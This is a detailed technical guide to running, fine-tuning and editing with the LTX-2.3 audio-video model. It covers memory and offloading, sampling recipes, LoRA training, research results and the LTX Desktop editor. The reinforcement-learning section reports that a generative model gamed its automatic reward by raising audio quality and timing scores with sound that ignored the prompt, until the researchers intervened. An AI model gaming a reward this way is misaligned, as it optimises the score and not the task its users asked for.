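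The last resort is offloading, which keeps the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and copies each layer to the card when it is needed. According to LTX's *PyTorch API*, `--offload cpu` does this, while `--offload disk` reads the layers from disk instead, which is slower but needs the least memory. The 46 GB of weights are spread over 48 blocks, so the card holds about 1 GB of them at a time, plus the clip.

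Offloading is slower because the whole model has to be copied to the graphics card on every pass. A PCIe 4.0 slot, common on recent computers, carries at most about 32 GB per second, so copying 46 GB takes at least 1.4 seconds. That adds about 12 seconds over 8 passes and nearly three minutes over 120. Software can reduce the delay by copying one layer while the card works on another. Even so, offloading suits the distilled checkpoint much better than the full one. Quantising the model first halves the amount to copy.

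With enough offloading, the model runs on cards with little VRAM. DiffSynth-Studio, a free toolkit for diffusion models, manages memory automatically and needs at least 8 GB of VRAM for LTX-2.3. A commenter on Hugging Face reports second-hand that someone ran LTX-2 in about 3 GB. Offloading can require a lot of system memory, though. The *LTX 2.3 RTX5060Ti* page on Hugging Face offers a workflow for a 16 GB card that uses 36 to 40 GB of system memory, and the workflow's maker gives 64 GB as the minimum.

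LTX's advice on smaller cards has varied. LTX's *How to Run a Video Generation Model Locally* repeats the 32 GB minimum and leaves 24 GB cards to the community. Another LTX page allows quantised versions on 16 to 24 GB and calls anything smaller unsupported. LTX's *Hardware Guide for AI Video Models* is the most generous, with 16 GB for previews and 24 to 32 GB for one person's production work. For the previous version, Nvidia's *Quick Start Guide For LTX-2 In ComfyUI* suggested four-second clips, at 540p on 8 to 16 GB and at 720p on 24 GB or more. Put together with the arithmetic, this gives a rough guide:

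| VRAM | What fits | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 8–12 GB | Layer-by-layer offloading | Short, small clips; no support from LTX |
| 16 GB | 4 bits, or 8 bits with offloading | Previews; the RTX 5060 Ti workflow stops at 1024 × 576 |
| 24 GB | 4 bits, or 8 bits with some offloading | About 720p; larger with patience |
| 32 GB | 8 bits | The distilled checkpoint in two stages |
| 48 GB | 8 bits with room to spare | The full checkpoint in two stages, by LTX's untested estimate |
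| 80 GB | 16 bits | Everything |

Lightricks's download page holds 156 GB of files, including old versions, and its sample command downloads all of them. The distilled checkpoint, one upscaler and Gemma take up about 71 GB of disk space.

### Full or distilled checkpoint

In most recipes, the full checkpoint's 120 guided passes and the distilled checkpoint's 8 passes cover only the first stage. The program then enlarges the result and refines it with a few more passes, which need no guidance.

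| Recipe | First stage | Refinement | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled checkpoint | 8 steps × 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Full, with text guidance only | 30 steps × 2 | 3 | 63 |
| Full, with all guidance | 30 steps × 4 | 3 | 123 |
| Full, with all guidance and 40 steps | 40 steps × 4 | 3 | 163 |

The number of steps differs between programs. SGLang, software for running models on servers, uses 30 by default for LTX-2.3 and 40 for LTX-2, and some of Lightricks's examples still use 40. Lightricks also offers a "high quality" recipe, for which SGLang's default is 15 steps. It uses a second-order sampler, which typically makes two predictions per step instead of one, so 15 steps take about as much computation as 30 ordinary ones.

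Lightricks's manual lists four refining steps for the distilled recipe. Hugging Face's code uses three, as does Good First Issue's *Align and expand official LTX-2 / LTX-2.3 pipeline support* (2026), a developers' task list for reproducing the official recipes. The manual probably counts the final noise level of zero as a step.

The distilled checkpoint needs its own noise schedule, which salmankhanpm, a Hugging Face user, copied from Lightricks's code:

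```
1.0 → 0.994 → 0.988 → 0.981 → 0.975 → 0.909 → 0.725 → 0.422 → 0
```

The first four steps lower the noise level by only 2.5 percentage points, while the last lowers it by 42. The model settles the layout while the latent is still almost pure noise, so the schedule concentrates its steps there. With eight evenly spaced steps, the first would lower the noise level from 1.0 to 0.875. Hugging Face warns in its LTX-2.5 notes that setting only the number of steps produces a generic schedule and "quietly" lowers quality. LTX-2.3 uses the same schedule, so the warning should apply to it too.

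The distilled model also offers less control. Without guidance, negative prompts have no effect, and users can't separately adjust how closely the video follows the text and how well the picture matches the sound. Users should leave the guidance scale at 1 (off), even though a table in LTX's documentation appears to recommend 3.0 to 3.5 for both checkpoints. Version 1.1 is the better starting point for most people. liltyn's copy of Lightricks's *LTX-2.3 Model Card* describes it as having better sound than version 1.0 and a different look.

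The full checkpoint is worth the wait when the distilled one keeps leaving out part of a prompt, or for a final version on a graphics card with plenty of memory. It also needs the 7.61 GB distilled LoRA for the refining steps.

### Choosing a program

People who don't write code usually use ComfyUI, a free program in which users build a workflow by connecting boxes that each do one job, such as loading a model or decoding a latent. LTX's *Quick Start* recommends it as the fastest route to a first clip. ComfyUI's LTX-2.3 workflow uses an 8-bit version of the full checkpoint, a slimmed-down distilled LoRA and a 4-bit version of Gemma, so it already includes most of the memory savings.

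Since August 2026, LTX's instructions for ComfyUI start from LTX-2.5 templates. LTX-2.3 users have to check which version a template loads, because the two use different text encoders. LTX still directs people to LTX-2.3 for adding sound effects to silent footage and for replacing dialogue with lip-synced speech, and warns against using LTX-2.5 files in those workflows.

Lightricks's own scripts cover more tasks than the other options. Besides text-to-video and image-to-video, they can generate video to fit a recording, fill in the motion between several still images, or regenerate a few seconds of a clip without changing the rest. They run from the command line and require Python 3.12 or later and CUDA, Nvidia's software for calculating on graphics cards, 12.7 or later. LTX's *System Requirements* page still lists older versions of both, but the code's documentation is the safer guide. Lightricks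 kept the LTX-2.3 instructions in its code repository through the summer, but the main documentation site has switched to LTX-2.5.

Diffusers, Hugging Face's Python library, suits programmers who already use it for other models. It did not support LTX-2.3 at release but now does, with the files in a separate repository, `diffusers/LTX-2.3-Diffusers`. Hugging Face's automatic sample code on Lightricks's main page points to the original repository, which lacks a file that Diffusers needs. Several people have complained about loading errors on the model's discussion page. Diffusers also uses the same default settings across LTX versions, so users have to enter the recommended guidance values for LTX-2.3 themselves.

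SGLang is mainly useful to people with several large graphics cards, because it can run the predictions that guidance needs at the same time, each on a different card.

### A five-second portrait clip

Suppose a user wants the violinist under the railway bridge as a vertical phone video, 1080 by 1920 pixels and five seconds long at 24 frames per second. The width and height must be multiples of 32 because each token covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. In two-stage generation they must be multiples of 64, because the first stage works at half the width and height and its frame must also divide into whole blocks. A width of 736 works in single-stage generation, where it makes 23 blocks, but not in two-stage generation, because half of it makes 11.5 blocks.

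```
width:   1080 ÷ 64 = 16.9    round up:  17 × 64     = 1088
height:  1920 ÷ 64 = 30      no change              = 1920
frames:  5 × 24    = 120     round up:  15 × 8 + 1  = 121
```

With Lightricks's scripts and the distilled checkpoint, the command looks like this:

```
python -m ltx_pipelines.distilled \
  --width 1088 --height 1920 --num-frames 121 \
  --prompt "A woman plays the violin under a railway bridge..." \
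  --quantization fp8-cast --offload cpu \
  --distilled-checkpoint-path ltx-2.3-22b-distilled-1.1.safetensors \
  --gemma-root gemma-3-12b \
  --spatial-upsampler-path ltx-2.3-spatial-upscaler-x2-1.1.safetensors \
  --output-path violin.mp4
```

Someone with plenty of VRAM can leave out the `--quantization` and `--offload` options. Lightricks's scripts take the final video size, according to Good First Issue. In Diffusers, the user enters the first-stage size instead, here 544 by 960, and the upscaler doubles it.

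In the first stage, the model generates the clip at 544 by 960 pixels, or about half a megapixel, the same base size that HaCohen and colleagues describe for LTX-2. This stage determines the composition, the movement and the timing of the sound relative to the picture.

The spatial upscaler then doubles the width and height of the latent without decoding it to pixels first. The enlarged latent has the right number of tokens but little new detail, so the program mixes in fresh noise up to a level of 0.909, leaving only 9% of the mixture from the first stage, and denoises again in three steps. The composition survives because noise obscures less of the content in a large latent, but fine details are lost, so the texture of a coat or the pattern of bricks can change between the stages.

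The standard recipe for the full checkpoint keeps the sound from the first stage and refines only the picture, while the distilled recipe refines both sound and picture.

The latent now has four times as many tokens. Judging by the widths of the network's layers, each refining pass takes about seven times as much computation as a first-stage pass at this size. The distilled recipe therefore takes as much computation as about 29 first-stage passes (8 + 3 × 7), and the full recipe as much as about 141 (120 + 3 × 7). This makes the full checkpoint about five times slower for this clip, although it runs about eleven times as many passes. Running all 120 guided passes at full size would take as much computation as about 840 first-stage passes, six times as much as the two-stage version.

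Finally, the VAE decodes the latent into 121 frames of 1088 by 1920 pixels, and the user crops four pixels from the left and four from the right. Removing the last frame makes the clip exactly five seconds long.

A 1080 by 1920 starting photograph also has to match the larger size. In its model card, Lightricks advises padding the input with −1, which is black on the VAE's scale, and cropping the same strip from the result. Enlarging the photograph slightly and trimming it also works, and leaves no black border for the model to continue.

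### Tiles and extra frames

A card that completes all the denoising can still run out of memory during decoding. The finished clip contains about 760 million colour values, and the decoder needs room for many more intermediate numbers while producing them. Tiled decoding needs less memory because it turns the latent into pixels one region at a time, with overlapping edges that the software blends together. Hugging Face says it is usually necessary to prevent out-of-memory errors. It takes a little longer because the decoder processes the overlaps twice, and a seam may be visible if two tiles come out slightly different.

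Refining the latent in tiles can also reduce the memory needed. In the method HaCohen and colleagues describe for 1080p video, the software cuts the enlarged latent into tiles that overlap in space and time, the model refines each tile separately, and the software blends them before decoding. The violinist's latent is 34 blocks wide and 60 high, so two tiles of 34 by 34 blocks would cover it with an overlap of eight rows. Each tile would contain a little over half the tokens.

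The drawback is that attention cannot reach across tiles. While the model refines the tile with the violinist's face, it has no information about her shoes. This does little harm during refinement because the first stage has already determined the overall scene, but tiling would work poorly for generating a clip from scratch.

The temporal upscaler is meant to double the frame rate from 24 to 48 frames per second, turning the 121 frames into 241 while keeping the clip at five seconds. In practice it is the least useful file in the release. The instructions in Lightricks's code repository reserve it for future scripts, and about a month after launch a user reported that it "seems broken". Generating at a higher frame rate from the start is safer, but requires computing more frames.

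Users have reported that the ×1.5 spatial upscaler corrupts the end of a clip, and one has posted a workaround. Version 1.1 of the ×2 upscaler is the better choice unless it would make the clip too large for the graphics card.

### When something goes wrong

The fix for an out-of-memory error depends on when the error appears. If it appears while the model is loading, the weights are too large, and a smaller format or offloading can help. LTX also suggests switching to the distilled checkpoint, but that file is no smaller than the full one, so the switch only avoids loading the separate LoRA. If the error appears during denoising, the clip is too large, and lowering the resolution or the number of frames helps. The same reductions help during refinement, as do tiles if the program offers them. An error at the very end probably comes from the decoder, which needs tiled decoding.

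A setting in PyTorch, the software library underneath, can help in borderline cases by letting it use scattered free memory. Lightricks recommends it alongside fp8:

```
PYTORCH_CUDA_ALLOC_CONF=expandable_segments:True
```

In ComfyUI, muting unused branches of a workflow prevents the program from loading models it doesn't need. LTX's guide also recommends a method that reduces the number of steps, partly on the grounds that fewer steps lower peak memory. Fewer steps save time, but the memory claim seems wrong, since each step replaces the latent from the step before.

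**Frozen clips** from a photograph are less common than in LTX-2 but still happen. The prompt is the easiest thing to change. A prompt that only describes the photograph contains no movement. Lightricks advises starting with the main action and then describing events in order, in a single paragraph of up to 200 words. Diffusers and Lightricks's scripts can also use Gemma to expand a short prompt.

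If that isn't enough, the user can lower the strength of the image from 1.0 to about 0.8, which leaves some noise in the first frame and lets the model depart from it. Lightricks's example first applies fairly heavy video compression to the photograph, presumably because a perfectly clean image looks more like a still than a frame of video. High text guidance can also make motion less natural. One user found that a character LoRA severely reduced movement. Lowering the LoRA's strength may help in that case. For images in the middle of a clip, Lightricks's keyframe script uses each image as a guide instead of replacing part of the latent with it, which gives smoother transitions.

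When the model gives a line to the wrong character, the prompt should identify the speaker by appearance and voice immediately before the quotation ("the older man in the grey coat says in a low voice"). Lightricks's training captions identified speakers in a similar way. No setting guarantees the right speaker when two people are on screen, and it is often quicker to generate each line as a separate shot with one visible speaker. If only one line is wrong, the script for regenerating part of a clip can redo the sound, the picture or both for those seconds.

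The model card lists English as its only language, and HaCohen and colleagues warn that speech is less accurate in languages and dialects with little training data.

Lightricks acknowledges on the model card that clips without speech can have poor sound. To improve it, users can describe the sounds they want, such as a train overhead or the scrape of the bow, and use version 1.1 of the distilled checkpoint. Supplying a recording is more reliable. Lightricks's audio-to-video script encodes the recording and holds it fixed while generating the picture, then puts the original sound in the finished clip instead of a decoded copy. Users can also replace the soundtrack afterwards with the LTX-2.3 workflow for sound effects.

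Clips near 20 seconds tend to drift. A 20-second clip at 24 frames per second has 481 frames, about four times as many as the violin clip, so memory also becomes a problem. The maker of the RTX 5060 Ti workflow promotes it as producing "near perfect" videos of 60 seconds, which conflicts with what HaCohen and colleagues found for LTX-2. It is safer to generate shots of five to ten seconds and use the last frame of each as the first frame of the next. Small errors still accumulate from shot to shot, but the user can reject a bad shot before continuing.

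### Making several takes

Many of these faults depend on the random noise that a clip starts from. Changing the seed, the number that determines this noise, gives a different take of the same prompt. If one take in three were usable, five takes would include at least one usable take 87% of the time (1 − (2/3)⁵).

Jung, Rho and colleagues (2026) tested an automatic version of this on LTX-2 in *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation*. In their "best-of-N" setting, the model generates several takes for each prompt, other AI models score them, and the software keeps the highest-scoring take. One scoring model measured how well the video matched the text, and another measured how well the sound and picture matched from moment to moment. The researchers weighted the two scores so that neither dominated just because it varied more.

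The selected takes scored 7.28% higher than a single take, averaged over seven measures. This overstates the improvement because the software used two of those measures to choose the takes, so they were almost bound to rise. One of them, the text-match score, rose 27%, from 0.503 to 0.639, though a percentage means little on a scale that can go below zero. The five measures not used in the selection rose by about 3% on average. Of these, the two that compare the text with the picture changed by less than 1% each, while those involving sound improved by about 5%.

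In one example of such an improvement, the prompt asked for four birds. The single take had three and left out a red head, while the selected take matched the description better. In another example, the helicopter in the selected take flew from left to right as requested. The researchers chose these examples, so the examples don't show how often selection helps.

The researchers saw larger gains with two weaker models, 24% and 31% on the same kind of average, using five and ten takes per prompt. Sixteen people who compared clips from those models also preferred the selected ones. LTX-2 may have gained less because its first take is already better. The same result probably holds for LTX-2.3, which has the same basic design, but the researchers did not test it.

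Choosing a take by a single score can backfire. One of the weaker models was given a prompt with a view from a window and the sound of an owl, which was meant to be heard but not seen. Selection by text match alone favoured a take with a bird's wing in the window. A person who watches and listens to five takes can avoid this mistake without the scoring models.

ComfyUI and Diffusers both let users stop after the first stage, compare small versions of several takes and refine only the best one. By the same estimate as before, making five small takes of the violin clip and refining one requires about 61 units of computation (5 × 8 + 21), compared with 145 for five finished takes and 29 for one. Users can therefore choose from five takes with about twice the computation of a single clip, which for most users is a better use of the time than making one take with the full checkpoint.

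## Fine-tuning the model for a style, a motion or a person

LTX-2.3 wasn't trained on a small company's mascot, so generating more takes with different seeds won't reproduce it reliably. Customers of a closed video service can describe the mascot or upload a picture of it, and anything beyond that depends on what the service offers. People who have the weights can train the model on footage of the mascot and keep the result as a file. LTX describes this as owning a model instead of renting one. Open weights also let other companies sell training as a service and let researchers change parts of the model that an API doesn't expose.

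### How a LoRA works

Full fine-tuning adjusts all 22 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 44 GB, and the gradients, which record how each weight should change, take up another 44 GB. Adam, the usual optimiser, stores two more 32-bit numbers per parameter, which adds 176 GB. The total is 264 GB before counting the memory needed for the clips, so full fine-tuning needs several data-centre cards.

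A LoRA avoids most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. A typical layer in the video stream turns a token's 4,096 numbers into 4,096 new ones by multiplying them by a matrix of weights, W. The LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

```
W′ = W + s · (α / r) · B · A

W: 4,096 × 4,096     B: 4,096 × r     A: r × 4,096
```

A reduces the token to r numbers, and B expands those into 4,096 corrections. The rank, r, therefore limits how many separate features of a token the LoRA can respond to. The user sets the strength, s, when generating a clip, while α is a scaling factor that stays fixed during training. B normally starts as all zeros, so an untrained LoRA changes nothing. LTX recommends first checking that clips made with and without the LoRA look identical at step 0.

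The two thin matrices have far fewer parameters than W:

```
W:                  4,096 × 4,096          = 16,777,216
LoRA at rank 32:    32 × (4,096 + 4,096)   =    262,144    (1.6% of W)
LoRA at rank 384:   384 × (4,096 + 4,096)  =  3,145,728    (18.8% of W)
```

Each of the video stream's 48 blocks has eight such matrices for self-attention and attention to the text. At rank 32, a LoRA for all of them has about 100 million parameters and is 200 MB in size. Its weights, gradients and optimiser state take up about 1.2 GB of memory during training, compared with 264 GB for the full model.

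Lightricks's distilled LoRA, which lets the full checkpoint generate in 8 steps, is unusually large. It has rank 384 and takes up 7.61 GB. At 16 bits per parameter, that is 3.8 billion parameters, or about 17% of the model's size. Distillation changes how the network removes noise from every clip, which presumably takes much more capacity than adding one character.

Most users need much less. *Setting Up A LoRA Training Run*, by Luxemburg and Beck, suggests a rank of 8 to 16 for a motion or camera move, 32 to 64 for a single character or style, and 96 to 128 for a world with many characters. Even these ranks may be higher than necessary, since LTX says that compressing a rank-32 LoRA to about rank 4 loses almost no quality. The trainer sets both the rank r and α to 32 by default, which gives a scaling factor α / r of 1. If the user raises r to 128 without changing α, the factor falls to 0.25,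 and the larger LoRA may perform worse than the smaller one.

### Steering the output with a reference video

The user controls an ordinary LoRA through the prompt. An IC-LoRA (in-context LoRA) also takes a reference, such as a video of a stick figure dancing, and the model generates a clip that follows it. Each training example pairs a reference with the video that should result from it.

The software puts the reference's tokens in the same sequence as the new clip's, so self-attention can draw on them at every step. This roughly doubles the sequence length, as Luxemburg and Beck explain in *What Are IC-LoRAs & How To Use Them*. The five-second violin clip would go from 14,080 tokens to 28,160, and self-attention would compare four times as many pairs. A reference at half the width and height adds only 3,520 tokens and raises the number of pairs by 56%. Lightricks used this half-size setting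 in *LTX 2 19b IC LoRA Union Control*, an adapter for LTX-2. This setting suits references that only convey structure, such as depth maps, but not references whose appearance matters.

LTX's *IC-LoRA Adapters* lists the ones the company has published. Those for LTX-2.3 include:

| Adapter | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Union Control | Depth map, edge drawing or pose skeleton | A new video with the same structure |
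| Motion Control | Paths drawn by the user | Objects that move along the paths |
| Ingredients | A sheet of characters, props and places | A scene in which they stay consistent |
| In-Outpainting | A video with masked areas or a small canvas | The missing areas filled in |
| Pixel Spatial Upscaler | A low-resolution draft | A version 2 or 4 times larger, with invented detail |
| Dub-It (beta) | A video of someone speaking | The same speaker with new dialogue |

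The catalogue also has restoration adapters that sharpen blurred footage, remove compression artefacts or colour black-and-white video. It now links to LTX-2.5 versions of these, so LTX-2.3 users should check an adapter's model card before using it.

IC-LoRAs need more data than ordinary LoRAs. Luxemburg and Beck say several hundred pairs can be enough for a narrow control signal, while Lightricks trained Ingredients on about 2,000 pairs at rank 128. An outside developer trained *LTX 2.3 SyFe Union Control*, which combines edges, depth and pose, on 19,740 examples for 5,000 steps at rank 128. As is usual, the developer trained the adapter on the full checkpoint and runs it on the distilled one.

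When real pairs don't exist, users can make one half of each pair with another AI tool. LTX advises generating the reference and keeping the target real. For example, to train a LoRA that makes people look younger, the user takes real footage of young people, generates older versions of them, and trains from old to young. If the target were generated instead, the LoRA would also learn to reproduce the other tool's mistakes.

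### Training your own

Lightricks publishes its training program with the model's code. The program originally supported only text-to-video and video-to-video, but a 2026 upgrade added modes for sound, extending clips and filling in parts of them.

Luxemburg and Beck's *How To Build A LoRA Dataset* recommends 25 to 50 clips for a character or a single effect. A motion needs around 50, and a broad visual style may need a few hundred. Each clip should last about five seconds and show one continuous action. The action should be near the centre of the frame because the trainer crops the edges.

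Variety in the training set matters more than its exact size. If a character always appears in the same kitchen, the LoRA will learn the kitchen too. LTX describes a LoRA trained on 243 images of a boat suspended in the air against a plain background. It couldn't put the boat at sea.

Every clip also needs a caption. Luxemburg and Beck recommend dense, concrete captions, while LTX's beginner's guide recommends shorter ones for narrow datasets. Captions can satisfy both recommendations by naming the subject in the same few words every time and using the rest for what changes, such as the setting, lighting, action and sound. A made-up trigger word for the subject keeps it separate from what the model has already learned. "Robot" would be a poor choice because the model already associates it with many things.

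Resolution and length compete for the same budget. In *How To Run and Monitor LoRA Training*, Luxemburg and Beck recommend about 8,000 tokens per clip and no more than 15,000, beyond which the run stops learning properly. Long, small clips teach motion, while short, large ones teach detail. Most users can mix two sizes in one run. For its own high-resolution work, Lightricks trains in three stages, each of which continues from the last:

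| Stage | Size | Frames | Tokens per clip | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 × 288 | 321 | 5,904 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 960 × 544 | 121 | 8,160 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 1920 × 1088 | 33 | 10,200 | 0.00002 |

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, falls so that the later stages refine the motion learned in the first stage without overwriting it.

The official trainer runs only on Linux with an Nvidia card. LTX's *Quick Start* recommends 80 GB of VRAM and offers a configuration for 32 GB cards that stores the frozen weights as 8-bit integers. *LTX-2 / LTX-2.3*, the manual for a community trainer, has a section on cards with 8 to 16 GB. People who have never trained a model can start the official trainer from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code inspects their clips and graphics card, writes the configuration and stops for approval before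 any heavy computation.

Lightricks's model card says that training for a motion, a style or a likeness, including the person's voice, can take less than an hour "in many settings". This is plausible for the training run itself, since fal's *LTX-2 Video Trainer User Guide* quotes 20 to 40 minutes for the previous version on hardware rented from fal, at about $9.60 for 2,000 steps. But collecting and captioning the clips takes longer, and a first attempt often fails.

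A likeness with a voice is also one of the harder things to train. By default, a LoRA changes only the attention layers. For a consistent identity, Luxemburg and Beck recommend adapting the feed-forward layers too, but they warn that doing this across both streams can degrade the sound, so the user has to select layers in each stream separately. The person whose likeness is used should have consented.

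### How overfitting shows

LTX suggests starting with about 1,000 steps. With 50 clips and one clip per step, the model trains on each clip 20 times. With too many steps, it starts memorising the clips. The first sign may be "loud bubbling" in the sound, which LTX calls the classic symptom of overtraining. Too many steps or too high a rank can also cause ghosting, where moving objects leave faint copies of themselves. Generating at a very different frame rate from the training clips causes ghosting too, so it makes sense to check the frame rate first.

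A lower training loss doesn't reliably mean a better LoRA. A more useful test is to keep three to five clips out of the training set and try to generate similar scenes. If the LoRA can only reproduce clips it trained on, it has memorised them. The trainer normally deletes older checkpoints, so users who want to compare them need to set it to keep them all. If a checkpoint from step 200 to 500 looks better than the final one, the run went on too long.

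If a character LoRA freezes the picture, LTX suggests trying strengths between 0.5 and 1.0 before retraining.

### Improving the model with reinforcement learning

LoRAs usually teach LTX-2.3 something new. In *AV-GRPO*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make it better at what it already does. Their method builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model generates several outputs for one prompt, other models score them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. This resembles generating several clips and choosing the best, but the extra generation happens during training rather than each time a user makes a clip.

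If both picture and sound differ between versions, a high synchronisation score may only reflect a steady scene that was easy to match. Xu and colleagues therefore fixed one stream's entire path from noise to finished result, generated eight versions of the other, and updated only the stream that varied. They swapped the two streams' roles every four steps. The method also saved enough memory to train the full model on eight 80 GB cards.

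The researchers wrote 5,760 prompts but stopped after 480 steps, when training had used a third of them. They tested the result on JavisBench, a benchmark for video with sound:

| Measure | Also used as a reward | LTX-2.3 | AV-GRPO as a LoRA | AV-GRPO, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture quality | Yes | 5.855 | 5.816 | 5.902 |
| Audio quality | Yes | 5.097 | 5.633 | 5.798 |
| Match between sound and text (CLAP) | Yes | 0.408 | 0.449 | 0.468 |
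| Timing error (lower is better) | Yes | 0.757 | 0.554 | 0.607 |
| Match between picture and sound (ImageBind) | No | 0.212 | 0.236 | 0.247 |

Audio quality rose by 14% in the fully trained version. More conventional reinforcement learning, which updated both streams at once, reached only 5.406. Some of the improvement was bound to happen, because training rewarded several of the measures the benchmark uses. The match between picture and sound, in the last row, rose by 17% even though training didn't reward it. Scores changed much less on a second benchmark, VABench, where a multimodal language model rated the clips. Audio realism rose from 3.830 to 3.878, and visual realism fell slightly. The paper reports no ratings by people, so it's unclear how much of the 14% a listener would notice.

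Training against automatic scores also caused problems in both streams. The audio stream learned to raise its quality and timing scores by generating sound that didn't follow the prompt, so the researchers trained it on the text-match score alone whenever that score fell too low. The video stream's pictures became increasingly overexposed until the researchers changed the weight given to each denoising step.

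These results suggest that LTX-2.3 is weaker at sound than at picture, and that better training could improve both the sound and its timing without a new architecture. The results are less informative about the picture. Xu and colleagues varied the sound with a noise setting of 0.8 but the picture with only 0.02, because too much noise can break the denoising. The eight pictures in a group were therefore probably very similar, which left few differences for the training to use.

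### Giving each character the right face and voice

When a clip has two characters and the user supplies a photograph and a voice recording for each, the model has to reproduce both people and keep each voice with its face. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Tencent adapted LTX-2.3 to do this in *Identity as Presence*.

Their version adds the photographs and recordings to the model's input as extra tokens, much as an IC-LoRA does. It also gives each person a different learned label, a set of numbers added to both their face tokens and their voice tokens. The prompts identify who appears and who says each line. A mask stops one person's reference tokens from using information from another's.

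This took far more training than a home user's LoRA. Chen and colleagues first trained the streams separately, on 150,000 hours of speech and 100,000 video clips. They then trained the streams together on 50,000 clips with matched faces and voices, which are much harder to find, and finished with 10,000 clips that show people from several angles.

They tested the model on 200 prompts with more than one person, using two strict measures. Face Match is the share of reference faces that appear exactly once. Speaker Match is the share of reference voices that come from the right face and don't overlap with another speaker's.

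| Version | Face Match | Speaker Match |
|---|---|---|
| DreamID-Omni, a competing system | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| LTX-2.3 with labels and speaker-marked prompts | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| The same without speaker-marked prompts | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Time positions instead of labels | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Trained in a single stage | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The adapted model still got 30% of the voices wrong in some way. When a second person joined the scene, the similarity between generated and reference faces fell from 0.78 to 0.60. Faces turned far to the side, covered faces and noisy recordings caused further failures.

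Chen and colleagues did not test the unmodified LTX-2.3, so their results don't measure how often it confuses speakers. But the labels helped considerably, more than the speaker-marked prompts did. The released model has no such explicit link between a face and a voice, so careful prompting alone probably won't fix the problem.

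## Using LTX Desktop

LTX Desktop is a free video editor with a timeline for arranging clips and a panel for generating new ones. ComfyUI and Lightricks's scripts produce single clips, which the user has to assemble in another program. LTX Desktop is a separate product from LTX Studio, the company's browser-based service, and has different features.

### How the app is built

The early documentation in the LTX Desktop code repository describes three parts:

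- The interface contains the timeline and the prompt panel. Its developers wrote it in TypeScript and React, the same tools many websites use.
- The Electron process connects the interface to the operating system. Electron is a framework for making desktop programs out of web technology. This part opens and saves files, exports finished videos with a free tool called ffmpeg, and starts the backend.
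- The backend is a small Python server on the user's own computer. It downloads the models, runs them on the graphics card and contacts outside services when a feature needs them.

The interface sends its requests to the backend at `http://localhost:8000`. "Localhost" is a computer's name for itself, so these requests stay on the machine. When the user clicks Generate, the backend either runs the model (local mode) or forwards the request to LTX's servers (API mode). The editor looks much the same in both modes. The clearest sign of API mode is the label "(API)" next to the model's name, which means the clip will cost money.

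### Installation and first run

The installers are on the app's GitHub page. LTX says Windows may show a SmartScreen warning, which users can get past by clicking "More info" and then "Run anyway". Mac users drag the app into the Applications folder and may have to right-click it and choose Open the first time. LTX provides separate Linux builds for x64 and arm64 processors.

The app downloads the models on first launch. Users may have to sign in to Hugging Face and accept a licence before downloading LTX-2.5, the current default. This is because the model has its own terms, separate from the app's permissive Apache 2.0 licence. LTX asks for 100 GB of free disk space, or 160 GB for users who want many add-ons. On Windows, the models go into a folder under `%LOCALAPPDATA%`, which is normally on the system drive, so that drive needs the space.

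The minimum download is much smaller. For the versions of the app built on LTX-2.3, LTX listed these sizes:

| Component | Size | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Core checkpoint | 20 GB | Any local generation |
| Fast mode | 0.5 GB | Quicker drafts |
| 1080p upscaler | 2 GB | Full-size output |
| Local text encoder | 5 GB | Keeping prompts on the computer |
| Image generation | 30 GB | Making still images |

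The 20 GB core checkpoint takes about an hour to download at 50 megabits per second. It is less than half the size of the 46.1 GB file on Hugging Face, so the app probably uses a quantised version. The components add up to about 58 GB, but LTX said a full installation takes around 160 GB. The Python software and the user's own clips account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

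If local models don't appear afterwards on suitable hardware, the most common cause is a stalled download, which the user can check under Settings > Models. Outdated Nvidia drivers can also cause this. LTX does not support local generation on AMD or Intel graphics cards.

### One edit from start to finish

To generate the violinist under the railway bridge again, this time for a longer film, the user types the prompt in Gen Space, the app's generation workspace. The user can add a photograph or recording, then chooses a size and length, such as six seconds at 1080p. Version 1.3.0, the current release, also has smaller preview sizes and a seed setting for repeating a result. Users can queue several takes and keep editing while the app generates them.

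The finished clip appears among the project's files, and the user places it on the timeline. Suppose the violinist's lips are out of sync with the words between the second and fourth seconds. The user marks those two seconds and chooses Retake, which regenerates them and leaves the rest of the clip unchanged. According to ScriptByAI, the app keeps the different versions of a clip in the timeline, so the user still has the original if the retake is bad.

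Extend makes the clip longer. Adding four seconds would bring it to ten and give the violinist time to put the instrument away. If a gap remains before the next shot, gap fill can generate a transition to it.

On a computer that generates locally, this edit uses two models. LTX lists LTX-2.5 Fast as the default for new clips and LTX-2.3 Fast as the model for local Retake and Extend. (An illustration on the same web page labels both tools "LTX 2.5 Fast", but the written description is probably more reliable.) The repaired and added seconds therefore come from an older model than the rest of the shot. The joins are worth checking for changes in skin texture, lighting and voice before going on.

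Earlier versions of the app used LTX-2.3 for everything. LTX offered it as Fast, for drafts, and Pro, which was slower but gave better results. ComfyUI and Lightricks's scripts are now better options for generating whole clips with LTX-2.3.

Finally, the user exports the film. ScriptByAI lists two formats: H.264, which makes small files that play almost anywhere, and ProRes, which makes much larger files that suit further editing. The app can also import timelines from the professional editing programs DaVinci Resolve, Premiere Pro and Final Cut Pro, so a user who already has a rough cut in one of them can generate only the missing shots.

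Version 1.3.0 also comes with 13 LoRAs and nine IC-LoRAs, including one that turns day into night. In ComfyUI, each of these needs its own workflow. The update also lets users control LTX Desktop from a phone or a second computer on the same network, after pairing the devices with a QR code.

### Was it "fully local" at launch?

In the launch post, LTX promised that people could run the editor "fully local on your own machine", with no internet connection needed after setup and no cost per generation. GamesBeat's *LTX launches AI model capable of generating 4K-quality creative videos* presented the app as removing barriers for independent creators, small studios and people in emerging markets.

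In March 2026, few people could generate video on their own computers with LTX Desktop. Doing so required Windows and an Nvidia card with at least 32 GB of VRAM, because the model's weights take up so much memory. The only Nvidia consumer card with that much was the RTX 5090, which launched at $1,999. Mac users and people with less VRAM could edit on their own computers but had to pay LTX to generate anything. There was no official Linux version.

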